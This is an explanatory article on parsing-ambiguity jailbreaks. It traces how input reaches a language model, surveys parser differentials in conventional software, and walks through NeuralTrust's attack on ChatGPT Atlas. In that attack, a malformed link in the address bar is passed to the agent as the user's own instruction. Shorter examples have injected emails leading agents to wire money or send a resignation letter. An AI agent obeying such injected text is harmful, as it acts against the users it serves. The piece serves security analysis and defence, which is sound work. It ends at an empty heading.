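# Jailbreaks that exploit parsing ambiguity in AI systems

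## How an input reaches a language model

A parsing-ambiguity attack works because two components of an AI system assign a different structure, type or source to the same input. For example, a filter may treat a passage as harmless text while the language model behind the filter treats part of it as an instruction. In OpenAI's Atlas browser, the address bar treated a malformed link as a command. Many of these attacks are also jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an AI system do what its safeguards exist to prevent. If a shop sets up its assistant never to give out discount codes, any message that gets a code out of it is a jailbreak, regardless of how the message works.

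Refusal training, the safeguard people usually have in mind, teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as writing a threatening letter to a neighbour. But the model is one of several components in a deployed assistant, and the others also affect how a request is handled, before and after the model runs. A parser is any component that turns raw input into structured parts for later components to use. A parser differential occurs when two parsers interpret the same input differently, and it can cause failures that refusal training does not address.

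An ordinary request shows where the parsers are. Suppose an office manager has an email open from a caterer about Thursday's lunch, which is for 18 people and arrives at 12:30 with the same menu as last month. The caterer first wrote 14, then struck it through and put 18 beside it. The manager types "summarise this email" into the assistant's side panel. Products differ in what happens next and in what order. For instance, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot Chat runs safety checks throughout the process and again before the answer goes back to the user. The sequence below is typical.

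### From the screen to a checked text

The interface first receives the user's keystrokes or click and has to determine whether they are a question for the assistant, a search of the mailbox, or the start of an email reply. Microsoft says that in Copilot for its business software, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, clicking a button labelled "Create an email" produces a prompt just as typing a question does.

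The phrase "this email" also needs a referent, so the application looks up which message is open and attaches its text. Microsoft calls this step grounding. Before sending anything to the model, Microsoft 365 Copilot can add text from files or other content it has found. The model then receives the user's three typed words together with a page of someone else's writing.

That page then goes through text clean-up. An email often arrives as a small web document, with fonts, links, images and sometimes text that no reader would notice. Reducing it to plain text requires deciding what counts as content and what counts as decoration. A crude program treats the caterer's strike-through as decoration and removes it but keeps both numbers, so the text now reads "14 18 people".

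Some clean-up happens after the model has produced its output. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes two such measures for the company's assistant, Gemini. Gemini does not render images from external URLs, and it replaces a suspicious link in an email summary with a note that it has removed the link.

The input next reaches the guard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels it safe or unsafe before the main model sees it. The system then applies a rule based on that label to decide whether the request goes ahead. The lunch email would pass, but a virology question to Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, may not. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a classifier can catch such a question and send it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability.

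Anthropic warns users in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that its classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Google tells users that Gemini in its Workspace applications sometimes leaves out only the malicious part of their content and answers from the rest, and sometimes uses none of it.

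### One sequence of tokens

The application now holds text from several sources, and it gives each piece a role, a label that identifies its source. The manager's three words get the role "user", and the model's eventual reply gets the role "assistant". OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format for its gpt-oss models, lists five roles, ranked for when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. If the developer of the email assistant asks for summaries in English and the manager asks for French, the developer's instruction outranks hers.

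In an early specification of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) stated that the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it. The specification also let developers use the user role for any data they wanted the model to have. So a programmer, without input from the manager or the model, could reasonably put the caterer's text in the user message, straight after the manager's question, or deliver it as the output of a mail-reading tool. Under harmony's ranking, the caterer's text would come third in the first case and last in the second.

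A chat template then joins the messages, each with a role and content, into a single string. It follows a fixed format, with marks that show where each message starts and whose it is. The format varies between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a popular library of open models, compares two models built on Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of instruction marks around each user message, and the other uses a label before each speaker's text. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong marks.

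A tokenizer then converts the string into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a language model takes as input. In OpenAI's sample output for harmony, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. Token 17 appears twice because it represents the digit 2.

Alongside these ordinary tokens, the tokenizer reserves a few control tokens for structure. In harmony, token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header (which contains the role) from the content, and 200007 closes the message. The tokenizer therefore determines both where to cut the text and whether a given run of characters is structure or content. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule for distinguishing structure from content, which is that only the template may introduce a control token. If an email contains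 the characters that spell one, the tokenizer turns them into several ordinary tokens.

In rough outline, the finished sequence for the lunch email starts with a mark that opens a message, the word "developer", the assistant's standing instructions and a closing mark. It continues with another opening mark, the word "user", the manager's request, the caterer's text and a closing mark. It ends with an opening mark and the word "assistant", after which the model begins to write.

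The model receives only this sequence. As Hugging Face puts it, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". On the screen, the manager's words appear in a panel and the caterer's in a window, but the model receives neither the panel nor the window. Only marks inside the sequence separate one message from the next, so if a developer forgets the tokens that open the assistant's message, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

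Edelman and colleagues point out that the source of any passage can, in principle, be identified by going back to the most recent control token and reading the role that follows it. A conventional program would follow this simple procedure every time. A language model, however, learns from training examples, and in nearly all of them other cues, such as the style of a message, also point to the right role. The model may therefore have learned to rely on those cues instead of the procedure.

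### The model and the program that reads its output

The model processes the sequence and generates more tokens, one at a time. These tokens determine whether it answers, declines, or requests a tool. Refusal training takes effect at this step because it changed only how the model continues a sequence, not any other part of the system. The lunch email gives the model no reason to refuse.

The email refers to last month's menu, though, which the model doesn't have. The model can't access the mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that specifies a mailbox search for the caterer's name. Another program has to recognise that text as a call and not as part of the answer to the manager, then extract the tool's name and the search terms.

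How strictly that program works depends on its settings. *Tool Calling* documents the options in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. In the "auto" setting, the model writes freely and a parser extracts any calls from the raw text, so the arguments may be malformed. Stricter settings force the output into the declared format as the model writes. This guarantees a valid call but, as the documentation notes, not necessarily a good one.

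Models also differ in how they write tool calls, so vLLM supplies separate parsers for different model families. The parser for Salesforce's xLAM models accepts several styles, including a bare list and a list inside a code block. Models normally use code blocks for examples meant for people to read, too.

Once the parser finds a call, the application can run it, refuse it or ask the user first. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete a Saturday's events, and Gemini lists them and waits for confirmation. A mailbox search would probably not need confirmation. The application runs the search, puts the result in a message with the tool role, adds that message to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Last month's email is now in the same sequence as the manager's request, and it has not been checked unless the developer also runs clean-up and the guard classifier on tool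 results.

Prompt injection usually arrives in outside text like this. An attacker writes text that a system treats as an instruction from someone it should obey. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, an attacker sends an email instructing the AI agent that reads the mail to wire money to a certain account. The injection works if the agent sends the money. The owner of the mailbox asked for nothing improper and may never learn why the agent sent it.

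### Refusals by the model and blocks by the system

Companies that build AI systems distinguish between a model that declines a request and a system that blocks it, though the two look much alike to users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers and offline detection as distinct layers of the company's safety approach. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly distinguishes training that hardens the Gemini model from the defences around it, such as confirmation prompts, link clean-up and classifiers. The distinction matters in practice because Google's engineers can change a fixed rule faster than they can retrain a model.

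According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models have the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which can decline requests. Mythos 5 is available only to selected customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that the underlying model is the same. If Fable 5 declines a request that Mythos 5 answers, the classifiers are therefore the most likely cause. Changing the classifiers can also change what users get, even if the model stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model in its own tests.

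A blocked request may produce no output from the model. Anthropic's developer documentation includes a sample response labeled "refusal" with 412 input tokens and no output tokens. Anthropic's guidance varies, which makes it harder to tell such a block from a refusal that the model wrote. *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's refusals as ordinary text responses, separate from those of the classifiers. The *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* gives both kinds the "refusal" label and uses a further field to identify the classifier if one was responsible, so a tester who records only the label can't be sure which safeguard acted.

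A system can also fail while the model behaves exactly as its developers trained it to. For example, the manager may get a summary that lists 14 guests because the clean-up program had already removed the strikethrough from the 14. The model read its input correctly, and more refusal training would not restore the strikethrough. The manager might also ask how to cancel Thursday's lunch, and the model might write a sample command in a code block. If the parser accepts calls in that form and the application doesn't ask for confirmation, the lunch will be cancelled. Each component does its job, and the harm arises because the parser treats an example as a real command.

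*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases where later components accept the output of earlier ones without checking it independently. This lets such errors pass from one component to the next. Schwarz, an independent researcher, tested commercial models from the outside and could not observe their internal routing, so his evidence can't establish how common trust inheritance is inside real products. The lunch example needs it in only two places. The model takes the cleaned text to be the email, and the application takes the parser's output to be the model's intention.

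## What a parser differential is, and when it becomes a jailbreak

Disagreements like the one over the caterer's struck-out 14 are older than language models. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith found examples in web software from as early as 2000. They describe eighteen cases, including some in certificates, phones, chat programs and email, and look for the root cause of each. They picked cases with a clear and publicly documented cause, so the survey shows how parser differentials arise but not how often.

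Ali and Smith model a format as a language L, the set of all inputs that follow the format's rules, and consider two parsers that both accept L. A parser differential exists if the two parsers build different parse trees for some input in L. A parse tree records how the parts of an input group together. For instance, the expression 10 − 4 − 3 has two possible trees. A parser that groups from the left computes (10 − 4) − 3 and gets 3, while one that groups from the right computes 10 − (4 − 3) and gets 9. Neither reports an error, because the expression is valid for both.

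Real cases differed from this model in several ways. The input is often invalid. In 2020, a security researcher known as Siguza found that several parsers in Apple's iOS accepted a malformed comment in XML, a common text format for structured data. One parser treated it as the start of a comment and skipped the text after it, while another treated it as a complete comment and read the same text as content. Attackers could use this difference because iOS represents permissions in XML. Ali and Smith add that two parsers may not target the same language, since their programmers may have had different rules in mind.

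Two parsers can also build the same tree but interpret it differently. GitLab, a service for hosting code, had a proxy that rewrote every web request of the type PUT before passing it to the main server. Some web frameworks let the sender override a request's type with an extra header. GitLab's proxy ignored that header but its main server followed it, so a request labelled as another type could pass through the proxy without being rewritten and still be treated as a PUT request by the server. Comparing parse trees would not have revealed the problem. Ali and Smith therefore want the model to cover what the parts mean as well as how they are arranged. They also want it to cover any intermediate version of the input that a program produces after parsing, such as a tidied web address, because two programs can differ there too.

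### Two readings of one Android file

An Android app is a ZIP archive. Its developer signs the contents so that a phone can detect tampering. Android used one program, written in Java, to verify the signatures and another, written in C++, to extract the files. The signature protected the user only if both programs found the same bytes.

Each file in the archive begins with a header and a name, followed by an optional "extra" field and then the data. The extra field varies in length, so the header stores the field's length as a 16-bit number. To find the data, a parser adds this number to the position where the name ends.

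The C++ program correctly read the number as unsigned, with a range from 0 to 65,535. The Java program read it as signed, so any value above 32,767 came out 65,536 too low. Suppose the name ends at byte 50,000 and the extra field has a length of 40,000. The C++ program reads the data from byte 90,000, while the Java program turns 40,000 into −25,536 and reads from byte 24,464. The Java program could therefore approve harmless bytes in one place while the phone installed different bytes from another.

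In *Android Bug Superior to Master Key*, Freeman traced the mistake to a late 2010 patch for a different sign error in the same code. Google's original Java version and a faster rewrite had both handled the sign correctly. When Freeman tried his demonstration on Android 2.3, an older version, the phone detected the tampering.

*Values in ZIP files are unsigned* (Hughes, 2013) made the Java program read the lengths as the C++ program already did. The change, recorded by the Android Open Source Project, added the same short operation to nine lines of code. It left the signature scheme and the C++ program unchanged.

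Fixing one disagreement between two parsers doesn't show that they agree everywhere. Freeman's next article, *Yet Another Android Master Key Bug*, describes another disagreement between the same two programs, over the length of a file's name. Root's broader change, *Reconcile differences between zip implementations*, was meant to make Android's C++ and Java zip readers behave the same way.

### Why parsers disagree

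The Android error was a programming mistake in one component. Other causes in the survey are harder to attribute to a single program, and several can combine in one case.

Parsers may disagree about delimiters, the character sequences that mark where one part of an input ends and another begins. Web certificates, which an authority signs to confirm that a website's name belongs to the applicant, provide an example. Some programs use a stored length to find the end of the name, while others stop at the first null character, a special character they treat as an end marker. If a name has a null character in the middle, the second group reads only the part before it. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, describe how an authority could read the full name and sign the certificate, while a browser read the shortened name and accepted the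 certificate for somebody else's site.

Similar trouble arises when two systems convert the same input to different canonical forms. A canonical form is the single version to which a system converts equivalent inputs before checking them. Many browsers, for example, convert the domain in a web address to lower case. In 2020, researchers found a flaw in F5 network equipment, where a front server forwarded only addresses that matched certain rules. If an address contained a semicolon, the front server left it in place, but the server behind it removed the semicolon and the text up to the next slash before determining which page to return. The front server therefore applied its rules to a different address from the one the second server used.

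When one format is layered on another, an error in one can cause damage in the other. Zoom sent chat messages as XML encoded in UTF-8, which represents each character with one or more bytes. Given a certain malformed character, one XML parser read three bytes as a single character and another read them as three. If the boundary of an XML tag fell within those bytes, Zoom's server read one message and the recipient's program read two. Sassaman and colleagues had proposed ranking differentials by the number of conversions between formats. Ali and Smith object that real systems are messier. Zoom's server rebuilt the XML with the malformed character still inside and sent it to another parser, so the data passed through the same formats more than once.

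Parsers can also differ where a specification leaves a question open. JSON, a widely used format for structured data, groups named values into objects. Its standard recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require them. If a name appears twice, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. Web addresses have a similar gap. When a parameter is repeated, the Go language's web library returns the first value and the Django framework returns the last. Both document this behaviour, so neither has a bug on its own.

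ZIP also allows duplicate file names, which led to a separate Android flaw known as "Master Key". According to *CVE-2013-4787*, its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, Android probably checked one of two files with the same name and installed the other.

One of the two readers can also be a person. In 2022, HP reported a malware campaign that used PDFs with another document embedded inside. The attackers chose a file name for the embedded document that blended into the PDF viewer's warning message. Users saw what looked like a statement that the file was verified, while the software treated those words only as a file name.

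### Proving that two parsers agree

Testing can find a disagreement, but if the number of possible inputs is unlimited, only a proof can rule one out. Whether a general method of proof exists depends on the grammar, the rules that define which inputs are valid and how their parts fit together.

The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by how powerful a machine must be to process them. A regular grammar needs only a machine with a fixed number of states, which is enough to check that a date has the right number of digits. A context-free grammar also needs a stack, a memory in which the machine can reach only the most recent item, which lets it match nested brackets. A context-free grammar is deterministic if the machine never has to choose between possible next steps, and nondeterministic if it sometimes does. More powerful grammars include context-sensitive ones, in which the rules for building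 a part can depend on what surrounds it.

A procedure exists to determine whether any two regular or deterministic context-free grammars accept the same inputs. For nondeterministic context-free grammars and more expressive classes of grammar, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the correct answer for every pair. Someone may still find a proof for a particular pair.

Many everyday formats fall outside the range in which a general proof is possible. Sassaman and colleagues class a format as at least context-sensitive if the value of one part affects the structure of another. Length fields do this, so by their account the Android archive is well outside that range.

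Ali and Smith point out that these results concern weak equivalence, which requires only that two grammars accept the same inputs. A grammar that groups arithmetic expressions from the left and one that groups them from the right can be weakly equivalent, yet the same expression can evaluate to 3 under the first and 9 under the second. Ali and Smith argue that the relevant property for parser differentials is structural equivalence, which also requires the same parse trees.

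Structural equivalence is decidable for all context-free grammars, including nondeterministic ones. The method rewrites each grammar so that brackets surround every group. In simplified form, 10 − 4 − 3 becomes [[10 − 4] − 3] when grouped from the left and [10 − [4 − 3]] when grouped from the right, so different trees produce different strings. Bracketed grammars are always deterministic, so the existing procedure can compare them.

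However, the result applies to grammars, and real software often has no clear grammar to extract. Ali and Smith note that programmers often scatter input checks throughout code that also does other work. One program they examined handled its input by running a general-purpose search command to look for a keyword. A proof about trees also would not have revealed the problem with GitLab's override header, because the disagreement there was over meaning.

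### The case for simpler formats

The language-theoretic security movement, or LangSec, proposes designing formats for which such proofs remain possible. *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020) describes LangSec as a way of thinking about secure programming and why attackers can exploit software. Bratus and Meredith Patterson, who contributed to the 2011 report with Sassaman, founded a LangSec workshop.

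The report advises designers to use the simplest grammar that does the job and, where possible, nothing more complex than a deterministic context-free grammar. Two teams can then build their own parsers with some hope of proving that the parsers agree. The report also criticises the usual reading of Postel's law, an old rule of internet engineering that software should be liberal in what it accepts. If each program interprets malformed input in its own way, the interpretations will sometimes differ, as Apple's and Zoom's did.

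Adding a filter doesn't remove this difficulty, because the filter works only if it processes input the same way as the vulnerable program behind it. Sassaman and colleagues argue that adding one can replace an undecidable problem about valid input with an undecidable problem about equivalence, which they call "hardly an improvement in the long run". They describe a database query filter, Dejector, that avoids the mismatch by using the grammar of the database it protects, but each version of the filter works with only one version of the database's parser.

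A guard classifier in front of a language model is also a monitor, but neither has a written grammar to compare with the other's. LangSec applies more directly to the conventional programs around them. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, by von Hippel and Miyazono, focuses on tool calls and on structured outputs, where a model must write data in a fixed format. Maitai, a company that routes requests to language models, told them that structured outputs appeared in about 21.2% of its customers' requests and tool calls in 32.7%. These figures come from one company, but they suggest that parsers of model output are already common. According to von Hippel and Miyazono, developers typically extend these parsers bit by bit as users ask for features, without much attention to how complex the grammar becomes.

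A 2026 flaw shows the result in an AI product. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires exact field names in messages. A Go software development kit for the protocol also accepted names with different capitalisation. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896* warns that a message could therefore have bypassed an intermediary that inspected the traffic. The developers fixed the flaw with a case-sensitive decoder, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-27896*.

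### The definition of a parsing-ambiguity attack

A parser differential isn't an attack in itself. The clean-up program that produced "14 18 people" could spoil a lunch, but nobody used it to get around a rule. The disagreement becomes a security problem when one component checks an input and another acts on it. An attacker's input x is a parsing-ambiguity attack if all of the following hold:

- A checking component reads x as A.
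- An acting component reads x as B.
- The system's rules permit A.
- The system's rules would not have permitted B.

Suppose the office assistant may order lunch for up to 20 people without the manager's approval. Someone submits an order that lists the number of guests twice, first as 12 and then as 120. The approval program keeps the first number and permits lunch for 12, but the ordering program keeps the last and orders lunch for 120. Here, x is the order, A is lunch for 12 and B is lunch for 120.

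The checking component could also be a signature verifier, a guard classifier or a person who looks at a link before clicking it. The acting component could be an installer, a browser or a language model. A and B may differ in structure (one message or two), in type (an address or a command), or in source (the user or an outsider).

If the rules permit both readings, the disagreement is an ordinary bug. If the approval program reads 120 and the ordering program would have read 12, the system refuses a harmless order, which is a nuisance but not an attack of this class. If the rules wrongly allow orders for 120 people, the office needs better rules, because the order would go through even if both programs read it the same way.

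The lunch order is also a jailbreak, because the 20-person limit is a safeguard on the assistant. The Android case was a parsing-ambiguity attack, since the verifier was the checking component and the extractor was the acting one, but it wasn't a jailbreak because it involved no AI system.

The nearest standard category is MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict*, number 436 in the research organisation's public list of software weaknesses. It covers cases in which one product handles inputs or steps differently from another and takes incorrect actions as a result. It is wider than the definition above because it includes accidents and doesn't require one component to check what the other does. OSV files the Model Context Protocol flaw under this category.

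### The repair test

The definition suggests a test for whether a successful jailbreak belongs to the class. The tester makes the two readings agree, keeping the model's weights, instructions and settings the same, and checks whether the attack stops working.

In the lunch example, the approval program could do this by passing its parsed version of the order to the ordering program, which would then order 12 lunches. Alternatively, both programs could keep the last number, so the approval program would find 120 and refuse. Or both could reject any order with two guest lines. The attack fails in all three cases because the ordering program can no longer use a number that the approval program hasn't checked.

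A customer might get a discount code from a shop's AI assistant by pretending to be the owner's grandmother. The guard classifier and the model both interpret the message as a grandmother's request for a code, so removing differences in how they parse it would not stop the jailbreak. Stopping it would require changing what the guard blocks or what the model refuses.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, come close to running the test on tool calls. They built attacks in which a guard approved one reading of a call and another program ran a different reading, while the model behaved as intended. Parsing each call once and sharing the result stopped every attack they built. Their defence included other protections, such as removing fields the approved format didn't list, so agreement between the parsers may not account for the whole result.

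The repair test is a way to sort causes, not an established laboratory procedure. If repairing the disagreement stops the attack, the disagreement was necessary for it, but other weaknesses may have been necessary too. For example, a filter might miss an instruction in a document because it extracts the text badly, and the model might then obey that instruction. Better extraction would stop this attack, but so would using a model that ignores instructions in documents.

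Some attacks contain no injected instructions, so training a model to ignore such instructions doesn't stop them. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes documents that lose visible text, formatting or the order of their contents on the way to the model, much as the caterer's email lost its strike-through. The paper proposes a defence, Prism, that removes the difference between the visible document and the model's input before the model reads it.

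A repair can also change more than the two readings. For example, an office that rejected every document with unusual formatting would stop many attacks that had nothing to do with parsing. A tester should therefore make the smallest change that produces agreement, and check that ordinary documents still work. An attack that survives the repair is also hard to interpret, because it may have a different cause or exploit a second disagreement that the tester hasn't found. Android's two archive readers, for example, had a second disagreement.

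The test is least reliable when the model is itself one of the parsers. If a tokenizer turns part of an email into a real control token, engineers can repair the tokenizer without changing the model. But a model may also mistake an outsider's text for the user's because of how the text is written, even if all the control tokens are correct. This mistake happens inside the model, so engineers who retrain the model to correct it no longer meet the test's condition that the model stay fixed. They could instead change the input, perhaps by labelling the outsider's text more clearly, but then the attack might fail because of the new wording rather than because the model identifies the source correctly.

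A tester also cannot see directly how the model read the input. A conventional parser produces a tree that a person can inspect, whereas a model produces text and a guard classifier usually produces only a label. If the email assistant follows an instruction from the caterer, it may have mistaken the instruction for the manager's, or it may have attributed it to the caterer correctly and complied anyway. Only the first would be a parsing error, but the assistant's reply could be the same in both cases.

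## When an address bar mistakes a link for a command

Some misreadings happen in conventional software before the model receives anything, which makes them easier to trace than mistakes inside the model. In October 2025, NeuralTrust, an AI agent security company, reported one in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser built around its chatbot. If a user entered text that looked like a link in the address bar, the browser could pass it to ChatGPT as a request from the user.

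### One box for addresses and requests

OpenAI released its Atlas browser for macOS on 21 October 2025. The address bar, or omnibox, accepted both web addresses (URLs) and plain-language requests. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) presented this as a convenience that gave users "faster, more useful results in one place".

Older browsers also use one box for addresses and searches, and they usually send text that isn't an address to a search engine. Atlas sent it to ChatGPT by default, as SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* explains. Both designs require the browser to infer what the user wants from the form of the text alone.

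Even when nobody is attacking, such guesses can misroute input, sending it to a component the user didn't intend. Dash (2025), trying out the new Atlas browser, typed a singer's name and part of an album title, hoping to find videos or playlists. He got an answer from ChatGPT, laid out to look like a web page. Atlas also had to choose between ordinary chat and agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types in the browser for the user. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had improved that choice and that fewer users should now send chat messages to the agent by accident.

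Sending the wrong text to an agent is riskier than sending it to a search engine, because the agent may act on the text rather than just return useless results. At launch, paying subscribers could have the Atlas agent open tabs, fill a shopping cart or work in websites where they had already logged in.

### How the link became a command

Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, describes NeuralTrust's attack. Suppose the office manager wants to see the caterer's menu and copies a link from a page that an attacker controls. The attack would proceed as follows:

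1. The attacker writes a string that starts like the caterer's web address, contains a small formatting error and ends with an instruction to open a florist's website.
2. The manager pastes the string into the address bar, expecting the menu.
3. Atlas checks whether the string is a valid address. Because of the error, it isn't.
4. Atlas passes the whole string to ChatGPT as a request from the manager.
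5. ChatGPT follows the instruction and opens the florist's website.

The check in the third step correctly finds that the string isn't a valid address. The mistake is in the fourth step, where Atlas treats the failed check as evidence that the manager is asking ChatGPT for something. This is a silent fallback, in which a program fails to handle an input one way and switches to another without telling the user. If Atlas had shown an error message, the manager would have seen that the link was broken.

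The fallback wrongly treats the input as a command instead of an address, and as coming from the manager instead of the attacker. The second error probably matters more for security. OpenAI's harmony format, for instance, ranks a user's instructions above text from a tool. If Atlas followed a similar ranking, the attacker's words would have had more authority in the address bar than on a web page the agent was reading.

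Under the definition, the manager is the checking component and ChatGPT is the acting one. She approves a visit to the caterer's site, but ChatGPT carries out an instruction to go elsewhere. People who check links before opening them often look at the domain, the part of the address that identifies the site. This is a sensible precaution when the address is valid, but here it misleads the manager because the domain she checks doesn't affect where ChatGPT goes.

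The attacker also has to get the string into the address bar. Jordà writes that a user could paste or click it, but his example of how an attack might work uses a "Copy link" button. SC Media points out that such a button could keep the user from noticing the odd text at the end until after pasting. Tangermann, in *Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI's New AI Browser*, contrasts this with earlier attacks on AI browsers, in which the agent came across instructions in a web page while working. An attacker using the address bar needs more help from the victim, but the instructions then reach the agent as if the victim had written them.

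### What NeuralTrust demonstrated

NeuralTrust showed that the agent opened a website named in the instructions. NeuralTrust owned the site, so the test did no harm. The result supports the main claim that an outsider's text could direct the agent through the address bar.

Jordà also describes two more serious attacks but reports no test of either. In one, the agent opens an attacker's copy of Google's site, set up to steal passwords. The demonstration covers the first part of this attack, since the agent opened a site the researchers chose. The user would still have to mistake the copy for the real site and enter a password.

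In the other, the instructions tell the agent to go to the user's Google Drive and delete Excel files. This is further from what NeuralTrust demonstrated. The user would need to be logged in to Google, and the agent would have to delete the files without asking first. OpenAI's release notes for Atlas describe an agent trained to ask before "many important actions", which may or may not have included deleting files. The other limits OpenAI listed would not have helped much. For example, the agent couldn't open files on the user's computer, but that limit doesn't cover Google Drive, which is a website.

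It is also uncertain whether Atlas checked the string less than it checks other text. Jordà first writes that Atlas interprets the instructions "with fewer safety checks", and later that address-bar prompts "may receive fewer checks" than text from web pages. The later wording fits the evidence better, because NeuralTrust didn't report comparing how the agent handled the same instructions from the address bar and from a web page. An agent might well accept a request to open a website from either source.

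Jordà does not give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a study's stated criterion of success. One success shows that the attack was possible, but not how reliably it worked. According to his timeline, NeuralTrust identified, validated and published the flaw on the same day, 24 October 2025, three days after Atlas came out. The timeline lists no earlier notice to OpenAI, so the method became public before OpenAI had any known chance to fix the browser. The report also includes no reply from OpenAI confirming or correcting its account of how Atlas worked.

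Later coverage sometimes treated the possible harms as actual ones. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks*, a machine-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, labels the case an "incident" because the flaw exists and someone could exploit it, but identifies no victim. The same entry labels some news articles about the attack as reports of a "hazard" because they describe no actual harm, and "hazard" better fits the published evidence.

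### Rejected as an address or accepted as one

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* gives a different account of the decision. According to its opening, Atlas accepted the disguised prompt as an address, and addresses face fewer restrictions than prompts. Jordà reports that Atlas rejected the string as an address and then accepted it as a prompt. Jordà instead compares the restrictions on prompts from the address bar with those on text from web pages.

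Later in its article, SecurityWeek comes closer to the original, saying that Atlas first treats the string as an address and turns it into a prompt only after the string fails inspection. The Hacker News also follows Jordà's order of events. Jordà's version is the better guide because NeuralTrust did the testing and neither outlet reports an independent test.

The two versions call for different repairs. Atlas rejected the address, so as long as the fallback stayed in place, a stricter check would only have sent more malformed links to ChatGPT. A stricter check would have stopped the attack if Atlas had accepted a bad address instead. A browser that corrected the formatting error and tried to open the address might even have been safer in this case, because the user would have gone to the site named at the start of the string, or to an error page if no such site existed.

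### The repairs and their cost

Jordà recommends that the browser parse addresses strictly and, if an address is at all ambiguous, refuse to open it and not switch to prompt mode automatically. This would stop the attack without any change to the model, so the Atlas flaw appears to pass the repair test. However, NeuralTrust didn't publish a trial of the repair.

This repair would make the browser less convenient. Someone who mistypes a genuine address would get an error message instead of help from ChatGPT. The browser would also need a rule for text that mixes an address with a question, such as a request to check whether a website is down. If it treated all such text as ambiguous, it would reject reasonable requests.

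A second proposal is to have the user choose between "Navigate" and "Ask", with a clear display of which is active. A user who chose "Navigate" and pasted the malformed link would get an error. However, this adds an extra step for many inputs and removes part of what OpenAI was offering with a single box. It also gives less protection to someone who pastes the link under "Ask", perhaps to get a summary of the page, because the attacker's words would still reach ChatGPT inside the user's message.

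Jordà also recommends measures that would operate before or after this choice, including treating prompts from the address bar as untrusted by default and asking the user to confirm any use of tools or actions across sites. These measures could limit the damage from a misrouted link, but they would also apply to commands that users typed themselves. Someone who often books trains with the agent would have to confirm many legitimate actions and might start approving them without reading.

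He also suggests labelling each token by where it came from, so that the model can distinguish text the user typed from text the browser took from a URL. In the Atlas attack, though, the user pasted the text and the browser found no valid URL in it, so neither label quite fits. The browser would need to record that the text was pasted, and even then the request might be the user's own, copied from her notes.

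Filtering by wording has more obvious problems. Jordà proposes removing natural-language instructions from anything that resembles a URL and blocking inputs that combine the start of a URL with a command. But news sites often put an article's headline in its address, and a travel headline may be phrased as an instruction to visit Lisbon. A request to summarise an article, followed by its address, also combines a command with a URL, and people would want to make such requests in a browser with ChatGPT in it. Removing the fallback wouldn't require any judgement about wording.

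### OpenAI's response and the end of Atlas

Tangermann reports that OpenAI did not respond when The Register, a technology news site, asked for comment on NeuralTrust's findings. News reports often quote OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". His remarks were about prompt injection in general, and Fortune (2025) cited them on 23 October, the day before NeuralTrust announced the flaw.

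OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes list no fix for this flaw in any entry up to 10 March 2026. Several entries describe an update only as "bug fixes", so OpenAI may have fixed it without announcing it. Other updates changed where the address bar sent text. From November 2025, users could make Google their default search engine, and in January 2026 OpenAI added a mode that switched between ChatGPT and Google depending on the query. After these changes, a malformed link might have led to a web search, but the notes don't describe how either setting handled such links.

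OpenAI did strengthen Atlas against other attacks, which are easy to confuse with the address-bar flaw. Fortune described one in which hidden code behind a button copied an attacker's text to the clipboard. A few days later, OpenAI gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published in December, concerns instructions hidden in web pages and emails. In its main example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email makes it send the user's boss a resignation letter.

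The December update included a model trained to ignore hostile instructions and follow the user's intent. That training may not help much with the address bar, where the browser presents the hostile instructions as the user's own. The model could still treat a strange request as suspicious, but it would have to do so even though the browser had labeled the request as coming from the user.

OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser. Its notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. In the notice, OpenAI doesn't cite a security flaw as the reason or explain how the replacements distinguish an address from a request. The retirement ends the risk in Atlas, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI ever fixed the fallback.

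### Prompts inside working links

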